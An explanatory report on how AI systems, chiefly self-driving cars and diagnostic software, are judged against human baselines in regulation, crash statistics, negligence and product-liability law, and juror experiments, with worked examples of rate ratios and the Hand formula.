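# Human Baselines in AI Regulation and Evaluation: Comparing AI with What a Person Would Have Done or Earned

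## What is a human baseline, and who uses one?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties the approval of self-driving vehicles to a human standard. The transport secretary must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That section of the Act had not come into force by August 2026, but the government has been trying since 2025 to work out what the standard should mean in practice. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) records how members of the public interpreted it in six workshops. One participant thought half of British drivers already met it. Others wanted the standard of the top 5%, and a driving instructor with 22 years' experience proposed that of an experienced driving instructor.

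Courts, vehicle regulators, medical researchers, people who test AI models and some tax theorists all judge AI systems by what a human would have done, or earned, in the same situation. None of them can observe this directly. When a driverless taxi makes a trip, no person drives the same taxi down the same street at the same moment, so anyone who wants the comparison has to estimate it from other evidence.

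A human baseline is the human performance, conduct or pay with which someone compares an AI system. It is a stand-in, sometimes a poor one, for the counterfactual, which in this report means what would have happened if a human had done the task instead of the AI. The reference human is the person or group that the baseline describes, such as the average driver, a sober driver or a specialist doctor. The reference class is the set of people, systems or situations from which someone draws the standard, such as all driving on the ordinary streets of Phoenix. Exposure is the amount of activity over which someone counts events, such as miles driven or patients screened.

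The British Act contains both a baseline and a counterfactual, and a vehicle can meet one without meeting the other. Automated vehicles are supposed to match careful and competent drivers, which is the baseline, and to make road safety better than it would otherwise be, which is the counterfactual. Suppose a self-driving taxi drives slightly worse than a careful and competent person, but most of its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk. It falls short of the baseline and still makes the roads safer. A taxi could also meet the baseline and make the roads less safe. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a crash study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, note that robotaxis cover many miles with nobody inside to be hurt, but that this benefit could shrink or reverse if the service puts more traffic on the road.

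### Four choices

Anyone who builds a human baseline has to choose the human, the conditions, the outcome to judge by, and a way to determine how well the human does.

A human baseline depends on which human is chosen. Ordinary crash statistics include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a benchmark made from these statistics measures how people actually drive, not how well a person could drive. They consider both legitimate research questions, which seems right, but "safer than a human" can then be true in one sense and false in the other. The British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft safety principles, places the careful and competent driver above the average one, because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated.

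Test conditions can affect a human baseline as much as the choice of people. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, asked people and 20 AI models the same two-choice questions about pictures. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, they got 67% right, and 13 of the models beat them. When people read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, they got 81% right, and only six of the same models beat them on the same pictures. Kang and colleagues recommend the untimed version as the standard reference because it best matches how testers treat the models, but they warn against treating it as the limit of human ability, partly because participants could not zoom in.

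For driving, the conditions to match are places and types of street. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, kept its driverless cars off freeways between 2021 and 2024, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeway crashes and miles from the human data. The human crash rate still varied widely by city, with 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. Most of the gap between those percentages comes from the difference in human crash rates. Some of it may come from reporting rules, because Arizona's threshold for a police-reported crash was $300 of damage and California's was $1,000.

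When studies compare crash outcomes, the same word can cover different events for automated and human-driven cars. A tow, for example, is a less reliable sign of a serious crash when the car is automated. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, a set of fifteen recommendations for studies of this kind, observe that a light knock can disable an automated car's sensors and leave it needing a tow, where a person might have driven the same car away. In US federal incident reports, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Damage is unlikely to explain this gap, since the automated vehicle was usually standing still when it was hit.

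Comparing injury rates has a similar problem, because a car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who could be injured, while a Waymo car may be empty. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate for all police-reportable crashes and 81% lower for crashes with injuries, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in those crashes were empty.

The remaining choice is the method, meaning the way of supplying the missing human. There are six main ones:

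- A hypothetical person: a court imagines someone reasonable and asks what that person would have done, as in the law of negligence.
- An observed rate: researchers count how often real people crash, or miss a tumour, and set that beside the AI's record.
- A simulation: engineers write equations for when and how hard a human driver would brake, called a driver model, and run them through the scene that the automated car faced.
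- A control group: in a medical trial, some patients get care with the AI and similar patients get care without it.
- Paid test-takers: evaluators hire people to do the same test as the model.
- An imputed wage: an economist or tax authority estimates what a human would have earned for the machine's work, although nobody received the money.

These methods fail in different ways. Nobody can measure a hypothetical person, so two judges who disagree about one have no data to settle it. An observed rate comes from real events but misses those nobody recorded, such as the many crashes people don't report to the police. Results from paid test-takers depend heavily on whom the evaluators hired and what resources they allowed. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls on developers to state how many people took part, their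 qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they had. Under the standard, a developer with no human baseline should explain why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or infeasible.

### Rates, ratios and confidence intervals

Most observed baselines are rates, meaning a number of events divided by exposure. A hundred crashes over a million miles is a far worse record than a hundred over a billion. American operators of driverless cars must report their crashes to the federal government, but no national rule requires them to report their mileage, and few publish it. Jang therefore compared only the mix of crash types. For example, the single-vehicle share of driverless crashes was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. The mix doesn't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often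 than people do.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats exposure as the opportunities for an outcome to occur. It argues that even with a proper denominator, such as miles driven, a comparison still depends on where and in what conditions the miles were driven, and on how the researchers built the human benchmark.

With two rates in hand there are two basic calculations. Write A for the AI's rate and H for the human rate:

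- difference = A − H
- ratio = A ÷ H

Waymo's 64 crashes over about 50 million miles give A = 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles, so H = 4.06. The difference is 2.78 fewer crashes per million miles. The ratio is 0.32, which is where "68% lower" comes from. A ratio is useful for comparing studies, but unlike the difference, it doesn't show how large the change is in absolute terms, because halving a common event and halving a very rare one both give 0.5. Multiplying H by Waymo's mileage gives the counterfactual count, about 203 crashes over the same 50 million miles. This count is an estimate rather than an observation, so the comparison is only as good as the reasons for believing it.

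Sixty-four is also a fairly small number, and with different luck it might have been 50 or 80. A confidence interval puts a range on this. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a procedure that, if they could repeat the study many times, would capture the true value in about 95% of the repetitions. For a ratio of two rates, where a and b are the numbers of events on each side, a common approximation is to divide and multiply the ratio by

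exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)).

With a = 64 and b = 900,509, this gives a range from 0.25 to 0.40, the same interval that Teoh and colleagues report. The whole range lies below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for Waymo's lower rate. For crashes involving cyclists, Waymo had three, which gives a ratio of 1.19 and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. These figures are compatible with Waymo's cars colliding with cyclists far less often than human drivers do, or more than three times as often.

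This kind of interval accounts only for chance variation in the counts. Teoh and colleagues had to read incident reports and judge, case by case, whether a reasonable person would have called the police. If they judged badly, the 0.32 is inaccurate, and the interval would not reflect that error. Scanlon and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under other assumptions to see how much the result changes, or favoring assumptions that make the automated car look worse.

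### One AI, three drivers

An invented example shows how much the comparison depends on which people are used as the baseline. Suppose an automated driving system has 2 crashes per million miles, and researchers have reliable crash rates for three groups of people.

| Reference human | Human crashes per million miles | Difference | Ratio | Verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 4 | −2.0 | 0.50 | 50% better |
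| Sober, attentive drivers | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.80 | 20% better |
| Sober, attentive drivers in new cars | 1.8 | +0.2 | 1.11 | 11% worse |

The AI is the same in every row, and all three verdicts are correct. Which one matters depends on who is asking. A city that expects robotaxis to replace a cross-section of its traffic has reason to compare them with all drivers. A sober person choosing between a robotaxi and their own new car should look at the bottom row. That row also shows that part of the AI's apparent skill may come from the vehicle, since new cars have automatic braking and other aids that help human drivers too. The danger is that someone will choose the row after seeing the numbers.

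Comparisons with stricter reference humans also require more evidence. Suppose the human rates are known exactly and the AI keeps crashing at 2 per million miles. By the formula above, the interval excludes 1 after about 4 million miles against all drivers, 39 million against sober, attentive drivers, and 173 million against the same drivers in new cars. Britain's Department for Transport left a numerical target out of its draft principles partly because it expects early deployments to be too small to show whether a vehicle had met one.

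Insurance data show how changing the reference human can affect a comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that used two human benchmarks. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with people driving the latest generation of cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer. The result changed little because Waymo's claim rates were far below both benchmarks. The choice of reference human matters most when the AI performs better than one group of people but worse than another.

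### Approval, fault and pay

People use human baselines to decide whether to allow a system into use, whether someone is at fault for a harm, and how much a machine's work is worth. These decisions have different requirements, so a single baseline won't suit all of them.

An average is a sensible measure for approval, which concerns a system's behaviour over many future trips. Fault concerns a single event, so a hypothetical person is a better baseline. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the primary contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes, yet all 64 count towards its crash rate. And a fleet that crashes half as often as people do may still hit a parked van that any driver who was awake would have avoided. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a proposal by the safety researcher Philip Koopman and colleagues that makes liability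 depend on whether an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" could have resolved the situation.

In Britain, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). The new Act also makes it a standard for approving automated vehicles. The department's consultation suggests that the behaviours it lists for approval could also help the transport secretary assess a particular collision and decide on sanctions.

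Taxing a machine on an imputed wage requires an estimate of what a human in its place would have earned, and a crash rate doesn't help with that estimate. A taxi driver's wage depends on how many people can do the job and what passengers will spend, and a machine that crashes half as often as a human driver doesn't do twice as much work as a result.

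## Can an AI be judged by what a reasonable person would have done?

Courts were comparing defendants with an imaginary human long before AI existed. The comparison belongs to the law of negligence, where someone who sues over an injury has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the injured person some care, as drivers do to other road users and doctors to their patients.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than the law requires. The required level is called the standard of care.
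- Causation: the injury would not have happened without the breach, and was a foreseeable kind of result.
- Harm: the claimant suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

The usual American test for whether someone breached a duty of care, as the legal publication Lawfare explains, is what a "reasonably prudent person" would have done, and a jury ordinarily decides what that is. Legislatures set the standard in advance for some situations, so breaking a traffic safety law, for example, can count as proof of unreasonable conduct.

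The reasonable person can be more careful than the average person. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, notes that an average person may occasionally text while driving, but a reasonable person would not. The standard also doesn't adjust to the defendant's abilities. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the neighbour's cottages burned. The court refused to ask whether the man had done the best his own judgement allowed. By the same logic, a developer couldn't defend itself over a crash by arguing that its software had performed as well as it could.

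Lawyers disagree about what makes conduct reasonable. *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) describes several rival readings, including average conduct, a weighing of costs and benefits, the conventions of a community, and morality. Sheppard considers the average-conduct reading a fringe one, but expects it to tempt people who want to automate the law because it is comparatively easy to compute. It could also tempt defendants in AI cases, since a company with a good crash rate has an interest in treating "better than average" as if it meant "reasonable".

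### What a precaution costs a machine

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the weighing of costs and benefits into algebra, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident that it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Under the Hand formula, failing to take the precaution is negligent when

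B < P × L.

Juries rarely do this calculation, and courts don't treat it as the whole of the law. But it shows a problem with judging a machine by what a person would have done, because the same precaution can be a much greater burden for one than for the other.

Two examples, with invented figures, compare the burden of a precaution for a person and for an AI. Suppose a second look at a brain scan catches one otherwise overlooked bleed in every 50,000 scans, and overlooking a bleed causes a loss of $500,000. P × L is then $10 a scan. The second look takes $20 of a radiologist's time or five cents of computing. Now suppose that ignoring a police officer's hand signals causes a $200,000 crash once in every million trips, so P × L is 20 cents a trip. Watching the officer takes perhaps a cent's worth of a human driver's attention. The maker of a driverless car needs a $30 million engineering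 project to take the same precaution, and the burden per trip depends on how many trips that cost is spread over.

| Precaution | Who takes it | Burden | P × L | Negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look at a scan | Radiologist | $20 | $10 | No |
| Second look at a scan | Software | $0.05 | $10 | Yes |
| Obeying hand signals | Human driver | $0.01 | $0.20 | Yes |
| Obeying hand signals | Fleet making 100 million trips | $0.30 | $0.20 | No |
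| Obeying hand signals | Fleet making 300 million trips | $0.10 | $0.20 | Yes |

Holding humans and machines to "the same standard" could mean requiring the same conduct or applying the same cost calculation. If a court requires only what a reasonable radiologist would do, the software could be allowed to skip a check that costs five cents. If the court redoes the calculation with the machine's own costs, a small driverless fleet could be allowed to ignore police officers, which nobody would accept from a human driver.

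### Judging what the machine did

In *Reasonable Robots*, the law professor Ryan Abbott (2020) criticizes the incentives that current law creates. He argues that it makes suppliers strictly liable for the harm their AI does, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, while people are liable only if they were negligent. Suppose human taxi drivers in a city injure 40 people a year, 20 of them through carelessness, and software doing the same driving would injure 30. A company liable for its drivers' negligence and for all the harm its software does would face 20 claims with the human drivers and 30 with the safer software.

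Abbott would switch to a negligence standard for an AI once its supplier proves that it is safer than a person on average. A court would then look at what the AI did, not how engineers designed it. Abbott expects this to be simpler to administer, which seems right for a car crash, where a video may be enough to judge the driving without examining the code.

A good average safety record can hide a specific weakness, but judging each act separately partly makes up for this. If a car is excellent overall but poor at noticing cyclists, its supplier would still be liable each time it hit a cyclist whom a reasonable driver would have avoided.

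The proposal works less well where the machine could have done better than any person. A car's radar might detect a pedestrian on an unlit road well before a human could, but the car might then fail to brake because of a software fault that the company knew about and could have fixed cheaply. A reasonable human driver would have hit the pedestrian too, so there would be no breach under a standard based on human conduct.

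Rane, a computer scientist, defends the reasonable person standard for a different reason, which is that intelligent and reasonable behaviour are separate qualities and AI research has concentrated on measuring intelligence. Rane wants developers to study the kinds of mistake a system makes as well as the number, and in particular whether a person could understand a mistake, work around it and limit the damage. Comparing a car with a human driver therefore has an advantage over measuring its crash rate, because people crossing a road rely on drivers to behave like drivers. A car that stops dead for no visible reason is hard for other road users to deal with, even if it rarely crashes.

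Rane also discusses a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision against an airline whose chatbot had given a customer false information. Rane argues that such cases depend on how a reasonable person could have understood the chatbot's words, so nobody has to work out what the chatbot intended. The reasonable person here is the customer, which makes the standard easy to apply to chatbots that mislead people. It is harder to apply to a car or a diagnostic system, because the court has to imagine a person in the machine's place.

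### A benchmark made of humans and machines

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, a *Vanderbilt Law Review* article on corporate liability, rejects the reasonable human as too low a bar, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing an AI with other AIs is often impossible, since many fields have too few of them for a meaningful baseline. Diamantis's solution is to put everyone in one reference class. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than all the humans and AIs doing the same kind of thing, taken together. For driving, the benchmark would be

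(human crashes + AI crashes) ÷ (human miles + AI miles).

Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles and AI systems have 1. The benchmark, which is the average across all miles driven, is 3.97 when AI drives 1% of the miles, 2.5 when it drives half, and 1.3 when it drives 90%. A system with 2 crashes per million miles would pass easily at first and become negligent later, without any change in how it drives. Diamantis sees this tightening as one of the standard's advantages.

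The test looks weak in the early years. When only one AI is on the road, the benchmark includes its own crashes, but they cancel out. If the AI drives a share s of all miles, its crash rate A is higher than the benchmark, (1 − s)H + sA, exactly when A is higher than the human rate H. The AI then only has to crash less often than the average human driver, drunk drivers included, which is an easier test than the reasonable-person standard that Diamantis thought too lenient.

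Diamantis also says that the standard would encourage firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those. That depends on whom the algorithm replaces. Once the benchmark has fallen to 1.3 crashes per million miles, a new system with 2 is negligent, even if it takes over trips from the remaining human drivers, who have 4, and so halves the crashes on those trips.

Like any crash rate, the benchmark is also a poor guide to fault in a single crash, and a claimant would often struggle to get the mileage figures.

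### Paying without a comparison

Strict liability makes it unnecessary to ask what a reasonable person would have done in the robot's place. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, point out that the threat of a lawsuit influences the people around a robot but not the robot itself. They propose a mixture of negligence and strict liability, which they model mathematically in a companion paper under the name "manufacturer residual liability". If the operator was careless, the operator pays. If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If neither was, the manufacturer pays, however careful it was. A court still compares the operator and the victim with a reasonable person, but it doesn't have to compare the robot with one.

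Guerra and colleagues leave the remainder with the manufacturer because some accidents result from what they call "design limitations". A self-driving car's software might have no data showing that one stretch of road is unusually slippery, or that teenagers use a certain street for drag racing. They argue that conventional product liability wouldn't treat such a gap as a design flaw, so the manufacturer has little reason to close it. Making the manufacturer pay for the crash anyway gives it a reason to build cars that learn about the road and share that information with other cars.

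The rule depends on how courts define a careless operator. Guerra and colleagues recount that airlines, not manufacturers, pay for the harm aircraft autopilots cause, partly because pilots have a duty to monitor the system and override it when it becomes unsafe. A carmaker could shift liability to owners in the same way by instructing them to watch the road at all times. Nearly every crash would then involve a careless operator, and the manufacturer would pay very little.

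*Just Strict Liability* (Tilley, 2022) defends strict liability as a matter of justice. It argues that negligence law requires people to notice others, work out from the social context what they are likely to do, and adjust in time to avoid hurting them. Someone who delegates this to a thing that can't do it, such as dynamite or an algorithm, wrongs the people it puts at risk, even if the decision was reasonable and the risk was low. Tilley distinguishes AI that supplements human care from AI that replaces it. A driver using driver-assistance features keeps control, so negligence is the right test. In a driverless car, nobody is exercising that care, so whoever deployed the car should be strictly liable for the injuries it causes.

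This has uncomfortable results. In the taxi company example, switching to software cuts injuries from 40 to 30 a year, but all 30 are wrongs, whereas half of the injuries by human drivers were nobody's fault. Tilley accepts that an efficient delegation can still be wrong. The comparison with dynamite is harder to accept, because a driverless car detects a child running into the road and brakes, by whatever means. The line between assisting and replacing a person is also hard to draw in practice, since a radiologist who glances at the AI's answer and signs the report is only formally in control.

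### Comparing the product with a safer product

Strict liability in American product law is less strict than Abbott's complaint suggests, because the claimant generally has to show a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the maker is liable for the resulting harm however careful it was. For a design defect, many American courts require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

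Under the alternative-design test, a court compares the machine with another machine. The car that failed to brake on the unlit road could be defective because a cheap software fix would have prevented the crash, even though no human would have seen the pedestrian. The test can also favour the manufacturer. Even if a car does something no sane driver would do, the claim could fail if nobody can show a design that would have prevented it at reasonable cost. In effect, the test applies the Hand formula using the cost of changing the design, and an injured person may need expensive experts to estimate the figures.

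A single trial can apply both kinds of standard. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone while Tesla's Autopilot was on. The jury judged the driver by what a careful person would have done and Tesla by its product and warnings, and it assigned about two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla.

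*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI resembles traditional products closely enough for existing law to cope, with some refinements. One refinement is to classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that the claimant would no longer have to find a better design. But it is not obvious what standard the data would have to meet, because there is no blueprint for a complete set of driving data, as there is for a ladder.

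The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the maker presented the product, its foreseeable uses, and any ability to keep learning after sale. The existence of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. Member states must have national rules in place by 9 December 2026, and the directive applies to products that go on the market after that date.

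That definition doesn't mention a human doing the same task, but what people are entitled to expect could still depend on a human baseline. Passengers in a robotaxi presumably expect at least the care of a competent driver, and a company that advertises its cars as safer than human drivers may be held to a higher standard. Negligence claims remain a matter for national law, since in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal to make them easier in AI cases.

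### Rhode Island's human comparator

A bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have written the comparison with a human into statute, but it never became law. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and certain versions derived from them. Developers would have been strictly liable for injuries to people other than users when the model's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". The bill excluded conduct that the user, or a company that had modified the model, intended or could reasonably have anticipated.

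The local news site What's Up Newp (2025) described the gap the bill was meant to fill. If harm comes from the way an AI works rather than from a malicious or careless user, the victim probably has no claim against the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

"Strictly liable" is slightly misleading here because, although the developer's own care would be irrelevant, the model's conduct would still have to fall below a human standard. This brings the bill close to Abbott's proposal. The developer would also have a defence if the model had met the standard of care for "humans who perform the same function". In a negligence case, this defence seems to repeat the original question but shift the burden of proof from the claimant to the developer. However, the human used for comparison may change from any adult of sound mind to a specialist such as a radiologist.

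The Senate bill died in June 2025, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). In February 2026, four representatives introduced a new House bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It has no cost threshold and would also cover injuries to users. It would also protect developers more, because meeting the human standard would be an "absolute defense", even against claims under the common law and existing statutes.

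That change could leave some victims worse off. Someone hit on an unlit road can currently argue that a cheap software fix would have prevented the crash. Under the 2026 bill, the developer could reply that a careful human driver would have hit them too, which might defeat the claim. The scope of the defence is also unclear, because it applies to a "covered model", a term the bill uses but no longer defines.

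Industry groups objected to other parts of the bills. Both bills presume that an AI had the state of mind a person would have had when acting the same way, unless the developer rebuts this. Gilrein (2026), writing for the technology trade group TechNet, objected that this improperly anthropomorphizes AI. But a court could apply the presumption without believing that a chatbot has intentions, because it would only have to decide what a person who sent the same messages would have intended.

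The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) raised a more practical objection, that a model's original developer has little visibility into or control over how others use it. The 2026 bill only partly addresses this. It excuses the developer if a user or modifier was negligent, but not if a careful company used the model in a way nobody foresaw. On 26 March 2026, the committee recommended holding the bill for further study (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026).

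### When the AI becomes the standard for people

Once AI is safer than people and automation is practicable, Abbott would have courts hold people to the standard of the AI. Nobody could meet that standard literally, since people can't brake as fast as a computer. In practice, people would be at fault for not letting the machine do the job.

Ordinary negligence law can already go some way in this direction. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although hardly any tug companies supplied them. The same reasoning could apply to a safer car. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles, automated cars have 1, and the average crash costs $50,000. Using the automated car then avoids 15 cents of expected loss per mile. If it costs 10 cents more per mile than driving yourself,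 driving yourself is negligent under the Hand formula. If it costs a dollar more per mile, or no such service exists where you live, driving yourself is not negligent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what counts as "practicable".

Experiments suggest that jurors may already count an AI's performance against a doctor, without any change in the law. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one such experiment. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that the participants were 1,334 adults living in the United States. They read about two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the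 radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned its error rates.

In every version of the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of the scans it passes as normal that are actually abnormal. Among these participants, only a third sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed.

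A good reason to give jurors this kind of information is that lawsuits show them an unrepresentative sample of an AI's warnings. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, but only ten show a real bleed. A radiologist who correctly dismisses the 90 false alarms but wrongly dismisses two of the real bleeds will hear from lawyers only about those two, both cases in which the AI was right.

How a radiologist works with the AI also affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding that the AI had correctly flagged on a scan. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. About 75% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist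 read it twice. The 53% is close to the 56% from the earlier experiment's story without AI, but the comparison is only suggestive because the groups of participants were different.

In these experiments the radiologist had seen the AI's warning and overruled it, so participants may have been punishing the radiologist for disregarding a warning. A warning from a human colleague might have had the same effect. To test whether jurors hold doctors to an AI's level of skill, researchers would need a scenario in which the doctor had no AI and someone ran one on the scan only after the patient sued.

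Choices of treatment show a milder effect. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants. In the story, a doctor treats a woman with ovarian cancer, choosing either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and she comes to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the averages for 1,202 Americans:

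| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The doctor's average rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether or not that dose was standard. It was 0.29 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose, whether or not the AI had recommended it. The AI's advice therefore affected ratings at least as much as customary medical practice did, but both effects were small, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment used only one story and collected ratings rather than verdicts.

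German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors. The doctors were more lenient overall than the American public, by about two-thirds of a point. But like the public, they gave a lower average rating to a colleague who had rejected an AI's recommendation of standard care (5.31) than to one who had accepted it (6.03).

A doctor who wants to avoid a lawsuit has a reason to go along with the AI even when it is probably wrong. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says that patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays more for health care.

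## Which driver must an automated car match?

After an accident, courts work out what a reasonable person would have done, but vehicle regulators have to describe the driver an automated car must match before the car goes on sale. The description must be detailed enough for a manufacturer to build to and an official to test against. Britain and the United Nations have chosen a careful and competent human driver as the standard, though neither has defined one precisely. Engineers have tried to supply the missing detail with driver models, but these differ in what such a driver can do.

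### Britain's choice of standard

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies its human standard at two points. Before anyone can use a vehicle as self-driving, the transport secretary must decide whether it can travel safely and legally, with particular regard to the safety principles. After that, the transport secretary must report every year on how the self-driving fleet is performing, covering both of the Act's aims, the human baseline and the overall gain in road safety.

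The Law Commissions, public bodies that recommend legal reforms in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered the question before the Act existed. As the Department for Transport recounts in its consultation, they proposed three possible standards. An automated vehicle could be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, meaning a crash for which that driver is to blame
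- safer overall than the average human driver.

The average driver is the easiest of these standards to measure and the least demanding. The no-fault standard is much harder for a large fleet to meet than for one driver. Many people drive for a lifetime, perhaps 500,000 miles, without causing a crash, but a large fleet can cover that distance in days, and one of its cars will eventually cause one. The competent and careful driver standard describes conduct, so people can understand it without statistics, but it doesn't include a numerical threshold for testing a car.

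Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions left the choice of standard to ministers. The government at the time then proposed the standard of a competent and careful driver, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. The present draft, published in June 2026, keeps that standard as a minimum, although the Act would have allowed a higher one.

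Supporters of a higher standard argue that "careful and competent" is a low bar even for people, and too low for a machine that can look in every direction and never gets tired. A higher bar might also help the industry, since the consultants DG Cities found that setting it above careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support for automated vehicles. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) similarly wants European rules to make manufacturers beat the current safety record for the service or area in question, because it thinks automated driving should help to meet road safety targets.

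The department replies that a higher standard would delay vehicles that are already safer than the average driver, and would put British requirements out of line with the UN's. One respondent also worried that very cautious automated cars would provoke people into driving aggressively around them. These arguments are reasonable. The department's argument that nobody has defined a standard above careful and competent is weaker, because its own call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent either.

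### Behaviours instead of a number

The draft lists behaviours to make up for the lack of a definition. Its ten principles require a self-driving vehicle to obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. It must interact safely with emergency services and all road users, particularly the most vulnerable. It must improve safety for everyone, stay within the limits of its design, and suit the territory where it operates. If a developer compares the vehicle with human drivers, the data should come from similar places and circumstances, and should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

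Officials already know how to assess most of these behaviours in people. The agency that runs British driving tests has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles, working with the agency that approves vehicle types. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority has a more specific standard in mind, a driver good enough to be accepted for training as a driving examiner.

Even if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet as a whole won't necessarily be as safe as one, although the department reasons that it will. An examiner can learn a lot from 40 minutes with a learner because a person who handles one roundabout well can usually handle the next. Software can drive well for 40 minutes and still have a fault that appears once in a million miles. Simulations and track tests, which the department also expects to use, can reveal such a fault only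 if somebody thought to include the situation that triggers it.

Some people wanted a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department gives several reasons for leaving one out, besides the small size of early deployments. Safety varies by type of road, and official statistics miss some collisions. Problems at some police forces have also made local records unreliable. And collisions are a lagging measure, so when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, the transport secretary couldn't know whether it had met the target.

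The timing argument is persuasive for authorisation but not for the yearly report. Judging the gain in road safety requires an estimate of how many crashes would have happened without automated cars, and that estimate is a number whether or not the principles contain a target.

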